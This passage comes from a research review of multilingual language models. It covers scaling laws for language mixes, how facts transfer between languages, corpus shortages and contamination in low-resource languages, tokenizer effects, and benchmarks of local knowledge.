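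The order of the training data also matters. The 2026 version of *M^3 Scaling Law*, by Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada at NEC, paired English with Japanese, Indonesian and Swahili. When text in the target language was scarce, the best recipe was to train mostly on English first and save most of the target language for a second stage. In the paper's fit for Japanese, cutting its share of all training tokens from 50% to 5% raises the loss by about 26% if the mix stays constant throughout, but by about 11% if the final stage keeps the same high share of Japanese.

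Longpre and colleagues similarly found that, for models of 2 billion parameters, continuing to train a multilingual model on one language worked better than starting from scratch until the training run reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Reaching even the lower figure in Swahili would take 187 passes through the Swahili corpus.

### Which languages help each other?

To measure transfer between two languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the target language alone and another on an even mix of the target and a second language. They noted the loss of the first model after 42 billion tokens and counted how many tokens the second needed to match it:

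transfer score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs ÷ 42 billion).

A score of zero means the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5 and the second language has replaced a quarter of the target-language text. A negative score means the second language hurt.

The resulting table covers pairs of 38 languages in both directions. Two languages help each other more if they share a script or a family, and script has the larger effect. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones. Both averages are negative, so the typical pair interferes a little. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative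 scores with every other language.

How much one language helps another barely predicts how much the second helps the first, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi do not. *ATLAS*, a summary on Google's research blog (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), gives some examples of good partners: Swedish and German for Norwegian, Indonesian for Malay, and Hebrew for Arabic.

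In larger models, language pairs that already helped each other did so slightly more, and pairs that interfered, such as English and Chinese, interfered much less. If the same is true of low-resource languages, larger models will gain more in Swahili from the same English text. The ATLAS formula does not capture this effect because its weights do not depend on model size.

But the evidence for low-resource languages is indirect. Longpre and colleagues measured transfer directly among only ten languages, the smallest of which was Hindi. They estimated the other scores by training a multilingual model further on one language, measuring how its loss changed in the rest, and using the results as inputs to a statistical model. Its estimates matched the measured scores well (R² of 0.85), but those scores were all for languages with plenty of text, so the scores for Urdu and Pashto are extrapolations.

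### The curse of multilinguality

The curse of multilinguality is the loss of quality per language when a model of fixed size is trained on more languages. Chang, Arnett and colleagues studied it in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), using more than 10,000 models of up to about 45 million parameters, covering 252 languages. For a language with a million tokens of training text, adding text in ten similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the language itself. For a language with a billion tokens, adding a billion tokens from other languages hurt as much as deleting 63% of its own text.

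Chang and colleagues concluded that training on a very large number of languages might not be best for any of them, but their results suggested that the problem would shrink as models grew. In their smallest models, the same addition was like deleting 88% of the text, and the benefit to low-resource languages was 12% instead of 33%. They listed their models' small size as a limitation, and ATLAS's largest model is about 180 times bigger.

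To measure the curse, Longpre and colleagues trained models on 4 to 50 languages, with an equal amount of text from each, and added the number of languages, K, to the basic formula:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D_t^β.

L∞ is the same as E, and D_t is the number of tokens per language. A positive φ means extra languages use up capacity, and a negative ψ means they help the model learn more from each language's own text. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. With the model and the text per language held fixed, quadrupling the number of languages therefore raises the size term by 16% and lowers the data term by 5%.

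A developer can offset the rise in loss from adding languages by training a larger model on more text. To serve r times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them, using the least compute, the developer multiplies the parameters by r^(φ/α) and the total text by r^(1 + ψ/β). For four times the languages, this means 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens. Each language then gets 32% less text than before, and transfer from the others makes up the difference. For twice the languages, Longpre and Ebrahimi give 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the tokens. The compute needed grows almost in proportion to the number of languages, as r^0.97.

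Under this law, the curse is mostly a problem for small models. The factor of 1.4 implies that α is about 0.45, so making a model ten times larger shrinks the size term by about 65%, including the part that comes from sharing the model among languages. Crowding is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap in the largest models. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also attributes the curse to limited capacity and to training mixes that overweight languages with poor-quality text, and casts doubt on the idea that adding languages is harmful in itself.

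The law may not hold for the languages with the widest gaps. Only one of the 12 mixes that Longpre and colleagues used, the one with 50 languages, included Swahili or Yoruba. The others consisted almost entirely of European languages and large Asian ones. The law also doesn't account for repetition, although a model trained on equal amounts of English and Yoruba must be trained on the same Yoruba text many times. It predicts the effect of adding Polish or Turkish better than the effect of adding Yoruba.

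### Does lower loss mean fewer factual errors?

These laws predict loss, not factual accuracy. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are ordinary words that a fluent model can guess from grammar and context. Suppose one token in a hundred states a specific fact, such as a name or a date. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 2% to 40% in every such case, its average loss falls by only 0.03. It could get the same reduction without learning any facts, by multiplying the probability it gives every correct token by about 1.03.

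There is some evidence that loss tracks performance on tests. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times, instead of on new text, made little difference to either the loss or the results on later tasks. Akimoto and colleagues checked whether loss tracks scores on Japanese benchmarks, but call their analysis preliminary. Chang and colleagues warn that their results apply mainly to predicting text and may differ for other tasks.

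Effective data is an especially poor measure of knowledge. Training repeatedly on 770 million Swahili tokens until they count as 12 billion can lower the loss as much as 12 billion fresh tokens would, but it can't teach the model any fact missing from the 770 million. The measure has the same problem with text in other languages, whose weight in the ATLAS formula may reflect shared vocabulary and grammar more than shared facts. Longpre and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to shared scripts and word fragments. The weight doesn't show whether a model can recall in Swahili a fact it learned in English.

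The laws could also underestimate how well models answer factual questions. Memorising a text raises the loss on new text, but it also helps a model recall the facts in that text. A large model trained on the Swahili Wikipedia 20 times may answer questions about it better than its loss suggests. None of these studies tested this.

The extrapolation in model size is also large. The largest ATLAS model had 8 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen 3.5 model has 397 billion in total, 47 times as many. ATLAS passed a test on model sizes held out of the fit, but those sizes were within the range of the experiments.

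### What uneven training mixes do to the prediction

The ATLAS law for the curse assumes that every language gets the same amount of text, which is not how companies train their models. According to Longpre and colleagues, only 8% of the tokens used to train Llama 3 were not English. The law of He and colleagues bears more directly on such mixes, because it includes each language family's share of the training text, p:

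L = (E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β) × p^(−γ).

He et al. trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages from five families. They found that the loss in one family depended on its own share of the training data and hardly at all on how the other families divided the rest. The exponent γ measures how much a small share raises a family's loss. It was 0.131 for the Indic languages, which in their grouping include Hindi and Tamil, and 0.068 for the Germanic languages, which include English. Doubling a family's share therefore lowers its loss by about 9% for Indic and 5% for Germanic.

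The exponent did not change with model size, so the law predicts that having a small share of the training text raises a language's loss by the same percentage in large models as in small ones. In the test runs, when Indic languages made up 7.9% of the text, their loss was 41% higher than in a model trained only on Indic text, at both 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with ATLAS, in which the penalty for sharing a model falls as the model grows. ATLAS covers larger models, and the law of He and colleagues predicted them badly when Longpre and colleagues tested it. But ATLAS varies how many languages share the text equally, while He and colleagues vary how unequally languages share it.

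If He and colleagues are right, developers could narrow the gap by changing the mix of training languages without making the model larger. The mix that minimised the total loss, after adjusting for how hard each language family is to predict, was 30% Indic and 13% Germanic. A company whose customers mostly write in English has little reason to choose that mix.

The smallest languages would need a much smaller share of the training run. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, giving Swahili a 0.1% share would repeat all 770 million available tokens 13 times, close to the range that worked best in Sedova and colleagues' mixtures. In a run ten times as long, the same share would repeat them 130 times, far past the point where repetition helps. Longer runs therefore add little in Swahili once the text is used up, but they can keep adding new English text as long as developers can find it.

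## Does a fact learned in English become available in other languages?

A fact learned in English often becomes available in other languages, but not reliably. A model can answer a question in Japanese using a fact that appeared only in Portuguese training text, but it fails far more often than when the question is in Portuguese. The gap is largest between languages with different scripts. Larger models recall more facts, but the share that carries over to other languages grows slowly with size, and in some model families it stops growing. Changing the language a model reasons in, or giving it a document to read, can help more than making it bigger.

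A wrong answer in German can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but can't retrieve it when asked in German. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), a post on Google Research's blog, gives an example of the second case. A model may correctly date the Sarwadharma inscription, an ancient artefact from eastern Java, to 1269 when asked in Indonesian but fail when asked in Chinese or German. Training on more Indonesian text would do little for the German speaker, who needs the model to link its languages better.

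### How recall develops during pretraining

The most direct evidence comes from OLMo-1.7 7B, a model trained mostly on English, because its developers published both its training text and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested about 120 of these checkpoints on 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. It estimated how often each fact appeared in the training text by counting the documents that mention both the fact's subject and its answer.

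English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely changed over the next 1.5 trillion. Arabic, Greek, Japanese and Korean levelled off even earlier, leaving a large gap with English. Spanish, Turkish and other languages written in the Latin script kept improving slowly. Longer training on a mostly English corpus therefore did little to make facts learned in English available in Arabic.

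Frequency explains most of the pattern. Across all languages combined, the logarithm of the number of documents containing a fact had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the finished model recalled it. In Russian, the model recalled almost every fact that appeared in more than a thousand documents. Frequency predicts recall less accurately for individual facts, though. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated recalled facts from the rest.

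| Language | Best dividing line, in documents | Facts the line sorts correctly | Facts recalled despite falling below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 1% |
| Japanese | 352 | 82% | 18% |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 28% |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 32% |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 14% |

The last column lists the candidates for transfer, which are facts that the model recalled although they were comparatively rare in that language. It probably overstates transfer. A Catalan fact could appear in 2,500 documents and still count as comparatively rare. Many of the facts also concern a continent or a religion, and these have so few possible answers that a guess is often right. Document counts are less trustworthy for languages that share a script, since "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French. Liu and colleagues conclude that transfer was limited in scale and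 mostly involved named entities.

These results come from one model of one size. Few developers release both checkpoints and training text, so it is hard to check whether a larger or more multilingual model would transfer more facts between languages.

### Facts documented in one language

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLeKTic*, a transfer test that works on any model, including commercial ones. They took Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and used Gemini to write questions from them. Annotators checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages, which left 384 questions. The model has to answer from memory. If a topic has no article in Hindi, there is probably little about it in other Hindi text, so a right answer in Hindi suggests transfer.

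The overall score is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly in both the article's language and the question's language. The transfer score is the same share, but counts only the questions that the model got right in the article's language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the article's language, which is in the last column.

| Model | Overall score | Transfer score | Accuracy in the article's language |
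|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6 | 77.0 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 | 22 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 | 9 |

Even with perfect transfer, Gemini 2.0 Pro would have missed more than a third of the questions because it could not answer them reliably in any language. Its successor gained about 4 points in the article's language but 12 in transfer, so most of the improvement came from better transfer of facts between languages.

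The transfer score for Gemini 2.0 Pro ranged from 23.5% for facts from Portuguese tested in Japanese to 100% for facts from German tested in Indonesian. Indonesian is unrelated to German but uses the same alphabet. Transfer also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi transferred to other languages 79% of the time on average, while facts from other languages transferred to Hindi 60% of the time.

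ECLeKTic is imperfect evidence about facts learned in English, since only 39 of its 384 questions come from English articles. It also includes no low-resource languages such as Swahili or Yoruba, where transfer could be much worse.

### Do larger and newer models transfer more?

Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The overall score kept rising with size, but the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and then gained only about 7 points over a further fivefold increase.

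Even those 7 points may not reflect better transfer, because a model that recalls facts more dependably gets a higher transfer score even if it transfers no better. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 3 of 10 attempts in both German and Japanese. Language makes no difference, but when a German attempt succeeds, the matching Japanese attempt succeeds only 30% of the time, and the score counts the other 70% as failed transfer. If success rates on different questions were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a model with no language barrier would have a transfer score of 67%.

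Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, correct for this by asking each question ten times in each language. For every question they take s, the success rate in the source language, and t, the average success rate in the others, and fit a straight line through zero:

t ≈ m × s.

The slope m measures transfer and equals 1 when language makes no difference. On ECLeKTic, gpt-oss-120b answered 25.4% of questions correctly outside the source language, compared with 18.0% for gpt-oss-20b, and its transfer score was 61 compared with 53.5. But m was about 0.82 for both, so the larger model, at six times the size, knew more facts but could not reach them any more easily from another language. Gemma 3's slope also levelled off on ECLeKTic as the models grew. On a short version of MMLU-ProX, which depends more on reasoning, Gemma 3's slope rose from 0.58 at 1B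 to 0.77 at 27B.

The effect of model generation differs between benchmarks in the same way. Bajpai and colleagues compared older models with newer ones that had overtaken them, separating the two groups at a knowledge cutoff of around January 2025. The median slope rose from 0.75 to 0.93 on MMLU-ProX and from 0.90 to 0.97 on school mathematics, although leaked test questions could explain some of the rise. The 20 models tested on ECLeKTic showed no such trend. Individual developers may still have made progress, since Gemini 3 Flash had the best transfer of all the models tested.

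Bajpai and colleagues consider the stall on ECLeKTic less important in practice because models can usually search for facts they don't remember. That is a fair point for a chatbot with search switched on and a language with good sources, but search doesn't help someone using a small model offline.

### Does a model give the same answer in every language?

Researchers often measure consistency as well as accuracy, but the two measures can be equivalent. Liu and colleagues calculate consistency by dividing the number of facts a model gets right in both English and another language by the number it gets right in either. OLMo could recall in English nearly everything it could recall in another language, so if it knows 80 facts in English and 40 of those in Korean, its consistency is 40 ÷ 80, or 50%, which is also its relative score. The same is true of directional consistency, which *Fair Fact-Checking*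 (2026) defines as the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in translation.

Comparing the answers themselves, including the wrong ones, gives more information. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 open answers per question in each language from four models, among them gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Maverick. The spread of answers varied systematically with the language. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models on the same trivia questions in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

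### Why a stored fact can be out of reach

The leading explanation of transfer between languages is that a model turns a question into an internal representation that depends little on the question's language, uses that representation to retrieve the fact, and converts the answer into the language of the reply. If every step worked, a fact available in one language would be available in all of them.

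Liu and colleagues found that OLMo's representations of the same question in English and another language became more alike for rare facts the model got right than for rare facts it got wrong. But the representations for the wrong answers also moved closer to their English versions during training, and the model still didn't recall those facts, so a shared representation isn't enough by itself. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that representations depend less on language as models grow, and others that found representations specific to a script.

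Names seem to be a common point of failure. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that a model hardly ever recalls a fact consistently across languages unless it represents the people and places involved similarly in each. Bandarkar and colleagues found a related effect in five reasoning models, which almost always reasoned in English regardless of the question's language. They used regression to separate the influences on accuracy in ECLeKTic and in MultiLoKo, a similar test with 31 languages. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question and the original fact shared a script. After accounting for script, sharing a language or a language family made no significant difference.

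A 10-point drop in a model's reading comprehension score in a language also went with a drop of 9 to 10 points in factual accuracy. In languages that models read badly, such as many low-resource ones, better comprehension might therefore recover more facts than better links between names.

To test whether names were the problem, Bandarkar and colleagues started each model's reasoning with the key name from the question in its original language and script. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points on cross-script questions and 0.5 on other questions. This closed nearly two-fifths of the gap between cross-script and same-script questions for Qwen3-235B, but less than a seventh for GLM-4.5-Air. Failure to recognise names is therefore part of the barrier, but most of the gap remained. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of careful reasoning about how a name might have been transliterated also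 produced only modest gains.

Training models to answer consistently across languages has had mixed results as well. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that made answers most consistent stopped working when the models had to write answers freely. A form of reinforcement learning carried over best to free answers and to new languages, and models trained with it had internal processing that was less specialised by language. That fits the idea of a shared representation, but it doesn't prove that sharing caused the improvement.

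### Reasoning in another language

If a fact is stored but inaccessible, a model might reach it by thinking in a different language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, using ECLeKTic and CLIKE, a set of general facts in 13 languages. In one version, the prompt told the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. In another, the model first considered where the fact came from and then picked a language to reason in. The table gives percent accuracy on CLIKE for some of the languages.

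| Language of the question | Direct answer | Reasoning in the same language | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in a language the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5 | 72.6 | 66.5 | 75.5 |
| French | 64.4 | 70.7 | 70.5 | 74.9 |
| Hebrew | 49.4 | 62.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Bengali | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| Arabic | 43.3 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| Japanese | 39.3 | 52.6 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

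Letting the model pick the language it reasoned in cut the absolute gap between English and Arabic from 23.2 points to 8.5 and the error ratio from 1.7 to 1.3, without changing its parameters. French gained as much from reasoning in French as from reasoning in English. Bengali gained 17 points from reasoning in English but almost nothing from reasoning in Bengali.

Some facts are easier for a model to recall in the language of the place they concern, so English is not always the best language to reason in. On ECLeKTic, reasoning in English raised accuracy by 9 points, and reasoning in a language the model chose raised it by 15. Letting the model choose even worked slightly better than telling it which language the fact came from (53.1% against 51.0%). Answers also became more consistent across languages than the gain in accuracy could explain.

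Diskind and colleagues then measured how often at least one of 13 attempts was right, which helps to separate facts the model lacks from facts it has but can't retrieve. For Arabic questions, 13 attempts in Arabic included a right answer 66.9% of the time, while one attempt in each of 13 languages did so 83.7% of the time. For English questions, the figures were 84.0% and 87.2%. More attempts produce more lucky guesses, and changing the language may make those guesses more varied. Still, the 17-point difference for Arabic questions suggests that the model had stored many facts it couldn't retrieve when asked in Arabic. Picking out the right answer is harder, and a majority vote over the 13 languages was right on only 66.2% of the Arabic questions.

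The effect was smaller in *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), where changing the language of reasoning moved average accuracy by 1.2% or less for two 70B Llama models and GPT-4o mini. Reasoning models that already think in English also get much of this benefit by default, yet Bandarkar and colleagues still found a script barrier in them. Caciolai and colleagues likewise found that a gap remained in their agent tests when models used more reasoning effort. Bajpai and colleagues estimate that Gemini models think for about 15% to 20% longer on most tasks when the question is not in the source language, so users of other languages pay more and wait longer for the same answer.

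### Giving the model a document

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help with ECLeKTic.

| What the model received | Overall score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 34.5 |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 |
| The name of the language in which the fact is documented | 41.4 |
| The title of the Wikipedia article, in that language | 47.4 |
| The relevant passage, in that language | 94.3 |

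The gains from the name and the title suggest that the model had stored some of the facts it failed to produce, although a title can also make an ambiguous question clearer. A right answer with the passage in the prompt shows only that the model can read one language and answer in another, not whether it had stored the fact. With the question alone, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in the article's own language about 55% of the time, so perfect transfer could have raised its overall score from 34.5 to about 55. Most of the improvement beyond that came from facts it couldn't reliably recall even in the original language.

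A document can be a short statement from a database. *MultiHal* (Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues, 2025) combined seven English tests and translated about 7,000 questions into Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and German. It paired each question with one or more paths from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as links between things, such as France, capital, Paris. It then scored three models' answers, with and without a path, by semantic similarity to the correct answer, where 1 means the same meaning. Supplying a path raised the average score by 0.12 to 0.36, and scores improved in all six languages.

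A working search system would probably gain less, because Lavrinovics and colleagues found the paths by looking for links between each question and its known answer. The benefit also varied by subject. On a set of medical research questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's similarity score fell from 0.645 to 0.167 with the paths, apparently because Wikidata covers the topic poorly. All six languages are high-resource European ones, so MultiHal can't show whether retrieval closes the gap in Yoruba.

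*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real search by giving models two whole Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. It tested only facts that were newer than a model's training data and that the model couldn't recall from memory. When only the non-English article contained the fact, five strong models, including GPT-5.5, found it about equally often whichever of the two languages the question was in. Three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English than when it was in the article's language. Size may explain the difference between the two groups, but the stronger models also differ in their training.

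Models often answered differently in the two languages when the two articles conflicted. Ki and colleagues planted a false version of each fact in one article, and every model tended to follow the article in the language of the question. With the false version in the non-English article, GPT-5.5 answered correctly 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% of the time when asked in the other language. Someone asking in a language whose Wikipedia is wrong or out of date would therefore often get the wrong answer, even if the model also had the correct English article. Fine-tuning nearly removed this preference in the 8B models, but it trained them to choose one account rather than tell the user that the sources disagreed.

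Bengali is the lowest-resource language in these tests. A search in Yoruba or Twi may find no relevant page. For facts documented in English, a search system could fetch the English page instead, and the ECLeKTic passage test suggests that a strong model can answer from it in Hindi or Japanese. It is also uncertain whether models can do this in languages they read badly.

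## What is missing from the text that exists in low-resource languages?

Low-resource languages are short of nearly every kind of text, especially text about the places where people speak them. Developers could get more out of the existing text by using better tokenizers and giving it a larger share of training. Neither change would supply facts that nobody has put online, and a model can't transfer a fact from English if no English text contains it.

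### How much text is there?

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's August 2026 blog post *How well does AI speak your language?*. Only about 5% of people speak English as their first language, according to Microsoft. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have a smaller share of web addresses than of speakers, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

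Developers train models on corpora, collections of text sorted by language and cleaned. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open corpus with 16 trillion tokens of English and 13 trillion in all other languages combined. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script but leaves out English, for which an older companion corpus, FineWeb, has 17 trillion tokens. The table gives the size of FineWeb2 in a few languages.

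| Language | Words | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 262 billion | 441 million |
| Hindi | 11.2 billion | 22.1 million |
| Bengali | 6.2 billion | 15.2 million |
| Tamil | 1.9 billion | 5.5 million |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | 3.0 million |
| Telugu | 0.89 billion | 2.0 million |
| Swahili | 0.57 billion | 1.2 million |
| Amharic | 0.24 billion | 0.4 million |

The corpus has three times as much text in Icelandic as in Swahili, though Swahili has at least a hundred times as many speakers. Yoruba is not among the 80 languages with the most text.

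The ratio of English to Swahili text varies by corpus. FineWeb has about 13 trillion words of English, assuming 1.3 tokens per word, which is more than 20,000 times the Swahili in FineWeb2. In MADLAD-400, the older corpus that Longpre and colleagues used for their scaling laws, the ratio is about 3,600. Some of the difference comes from deduplication. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each web crawl, so a page that stays online for years can count many times, while FineWeb2 removes them across all crawls.

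Crawling more of the web adds proportionally less text for small languages than for English. The HPLT 3.0 dataset draws on almost five times as much data from Common Crawl as its predecessor did. Its English text quadrupled, but its Basque text grew by only 60%, to 3.2 billion tokens. Part of this difference arises because Oepen and colleagues removed duplicates more strictly in Basque than in English.

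### What does the text contain?

Much of the text in the smallest languages is religious or comes from Wikipedia. In 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages in HPLT 3.0, many of them African, in which biblical sites alone supplied more than half. A model can learn a lot of grammar from a Bible translation, but nothing about subjects such as vaccines or tax law.

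Wikipedia covers more subjects, but some of its smaller editions consist largely of articles written by bots. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) audits corpora in Lombard, a language of northern Italy. Only 7% of the text it sampled from CulturaX, a widely used corpus, was usable. The rest was boilerplate, nearly all of it automatically generated stubs about towns and public transport stops.

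Many pages are also in the wrong language. Developers sort web pages with a small classifier, and even an accurate one does badly on rare languages. Suppose one page in 100,000 is in a certain language, and the classifier finds all of those pages but also mislabels one in 10,000 of the others as that language. It collects ten wrong pages for every right one, so 91% of the corpus is in some other language. Penedo and colleagues report contamination of more than 90% in some cases. About a third of the languages in their data had contamination above 10% before they added a filter that checks each page for words typical of the language.

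The best Swahili model came from discarding almost 65% of the pages that the classifier had labelled as Swahili. Some errors probably remain in the finished corpus. Middle High German, which nobody has spoken for about 500 years, takes up more disk space in FineWeb2 than Swahili does.

The Yoruba text in HPLT 3.0 appears cleaner than one might expect. Native or fluent speakers inspected random samples in 23 languages and estimated that 4% to 11% of the Yoruba documents were in another language and that 7% to 16% contained artifacts such as stray menu items or cut-off sentences. For English, the estimate for artifacts was 29% to 43%. These judgements are subjective (one Czech inspector called 34% of the texts unnatural and another 1%), but Yoruba's main problem appears to be that it has little text and that the text covers few subjects.

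When text is scarce, filtering it for quality can leave too little to train on. The Swiss Apertus project filtered its web text only in the 20 languages with the most data, because the volume drops so quickly after that (*Apertus*, 2025). Apertus's 70B model barely beat its 8B model on INCLUDE-2.0, though nobody has tested whether unfiltered text is the reason.

Experts can improve a corpus without adding any text. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, but corpora that specialists built for a single language sometimes beat it. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) proposes automatic tests that run every time someone rebuilds a corpus, and stresses that the tests have to come from people who know the language.

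### Are some languages harder for models, or do developers handle them badly?

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why models do worse in some languages. It concludes that most of the disparity comes from developers' choices about how the tokenizer splits text, how much training each language gets, and how languages share the model's parameters, and that the languages themselves are seldom the cause.

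Tokenizers put many languages at a disadvantage, partly because of how computers store text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. One written unit in Hindi can combine several three-byte characters. Most tokenizers start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbours into longer tokens until they reach a fixed vocabulary size. If most of the text is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other scripts stay split into fragments. *BHARATI* (2026), a paper on tokenizers for Indian languages, cites a comparison of 52 languages by Petrov and colleagues in which the same content took up to 15 times as many tokens as in English.

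Developers usually budget training in tokens, so a language whose words are split into more tokens gets less content for the same budget. Dividing Oepen and colleagues' token counts for FineWeb2 by Penedo and colleagues' word counts gives about 1.3 tokens per word in Spanish, 1.9 in Ukrainian, 2.1 in Basque and 2.4 in Finnish. At these rates, 10 billion tokens contain 7.9 billion words of Spanish but only 4.2 billion of Finnish. The shortfall in content is smaller than the word counts suggest, because Finnish often uses a word ending where Spanish uses a separate word. Splitting words can also hide the stems and endings that a language reuses, which makes its grammar harder to learn.

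The best evidence for Shani and colleagues' view comes from studies that correct for these effects. In a 2018 comparison of 21 languages, Cotterell and colleagues found that models did worse in languages with many word forms. Later work, including a 2025 paper by Arnett and Bergen, found that the number of word forms was a much weaker predictor of performance after correcting for tokenization or the amount of text. Tokenizers that split words at meaningful boundaries also narrowed the differences.

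This may not apply to factual reliability. Much of the research measures how well models predict text, and Shani and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do this well and still perform badly on tasks. More efficient tokenizers also don't always produce better models. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports a more compact tokenizer for Somali, but its developers have not yet trained a language model with it. Shani and colleagues also warn that the research may underrepresent truly low-resource languages, where the causes could be different.

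A shortage of text seems to explain the gap between Qwen3-235B's Telugu and Yoruba scores better than tokenization does. Telugu's script takes three bytes per character, and its words are long with many endings, so tokenization should hurt it more than Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet. Yet the model scored far higher in Telugu on MMLU-ProX. That benchmark ranks Telugu below Yoruba in resources, but FineWeb2 has far more Telugu text. Alibaba's private training data may differ from FineWeb2, so this evidence is only suggestive.

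Design choices probably matter most for languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Hindi. A developer could give Hindi's 11 billion words a larger share of training before repetition stopped helping. For Swahili, repetition would stop helping much sooner, after roughly 15 to 20 passes over its 0.57 billion words. A better tokenizer would let a model learn more efficiently from those words but would not add any facts to them.

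### Which facts can't transfer from English?

INCLUDE-2.0, the collection of local exam questions in 91 languages, separates facts by where people have written them down. Romanou and colleagues define four types:

- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in physics or anatomy.
- Region-conditional questions have answers that depend on the country, such as the voting age or a speed limit.
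- Region-anchored questions concern a particular place but have one widely documented answer, such as the date of a major war.
- Region-embedded questions also have one answer, but people have recorded it mainly in local-language or specialised regional sources. Examples are traditional instruments, folk customs and local historical figures.

English text can supply the region-anchored facts but few of the region-embedded ones. The table gives accuracy in the original language, in percent.

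| Model | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 11.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 13.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 16.3 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.4 | 62.5 | 16.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 46.9 | 21.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.5 | 36.1 | 14.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | 45.3 | 20.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4 | 29.5 | 8.9 points |

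The difference averages 14.5 points for the four commercial models. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse families, the largest model beat the smallest on both types of fact, but by more on the widely documented (region-anchored) ones. Qwen 3 gained slightly more on the region-embedded ones, and Apertus hardly improved on either. From 8B to 70B, Llama 3.1 gained 27 points on region-anchored questions and 16 on region-embedded ones. The 8B model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on the region-embedded questions, which left little room for a difference to show. After a correction for guessing, Llama knew about 6% of the region-embedded facts at 8B and 27% at 70B.

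The commercial models scored 6 to 12 points higher on region-embedded questions in the original language than in English, a bigger advantage than any of them had on region-agnostic questions. The models seem to have learned some local facts from local-language text that they have trouble recalling in English. Mistranslated local terms could explain part of the difference.

The categories are uncertain. GPT-5.5 assigned them, partly by judging whether English-language sources document a fact well, and it may have based that judgement on whether it recognised the fact. If so, it would have labelled questions that are hard for models as region-embedded, which would inflate the difference.

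#### Questions that defeat the models in both languages

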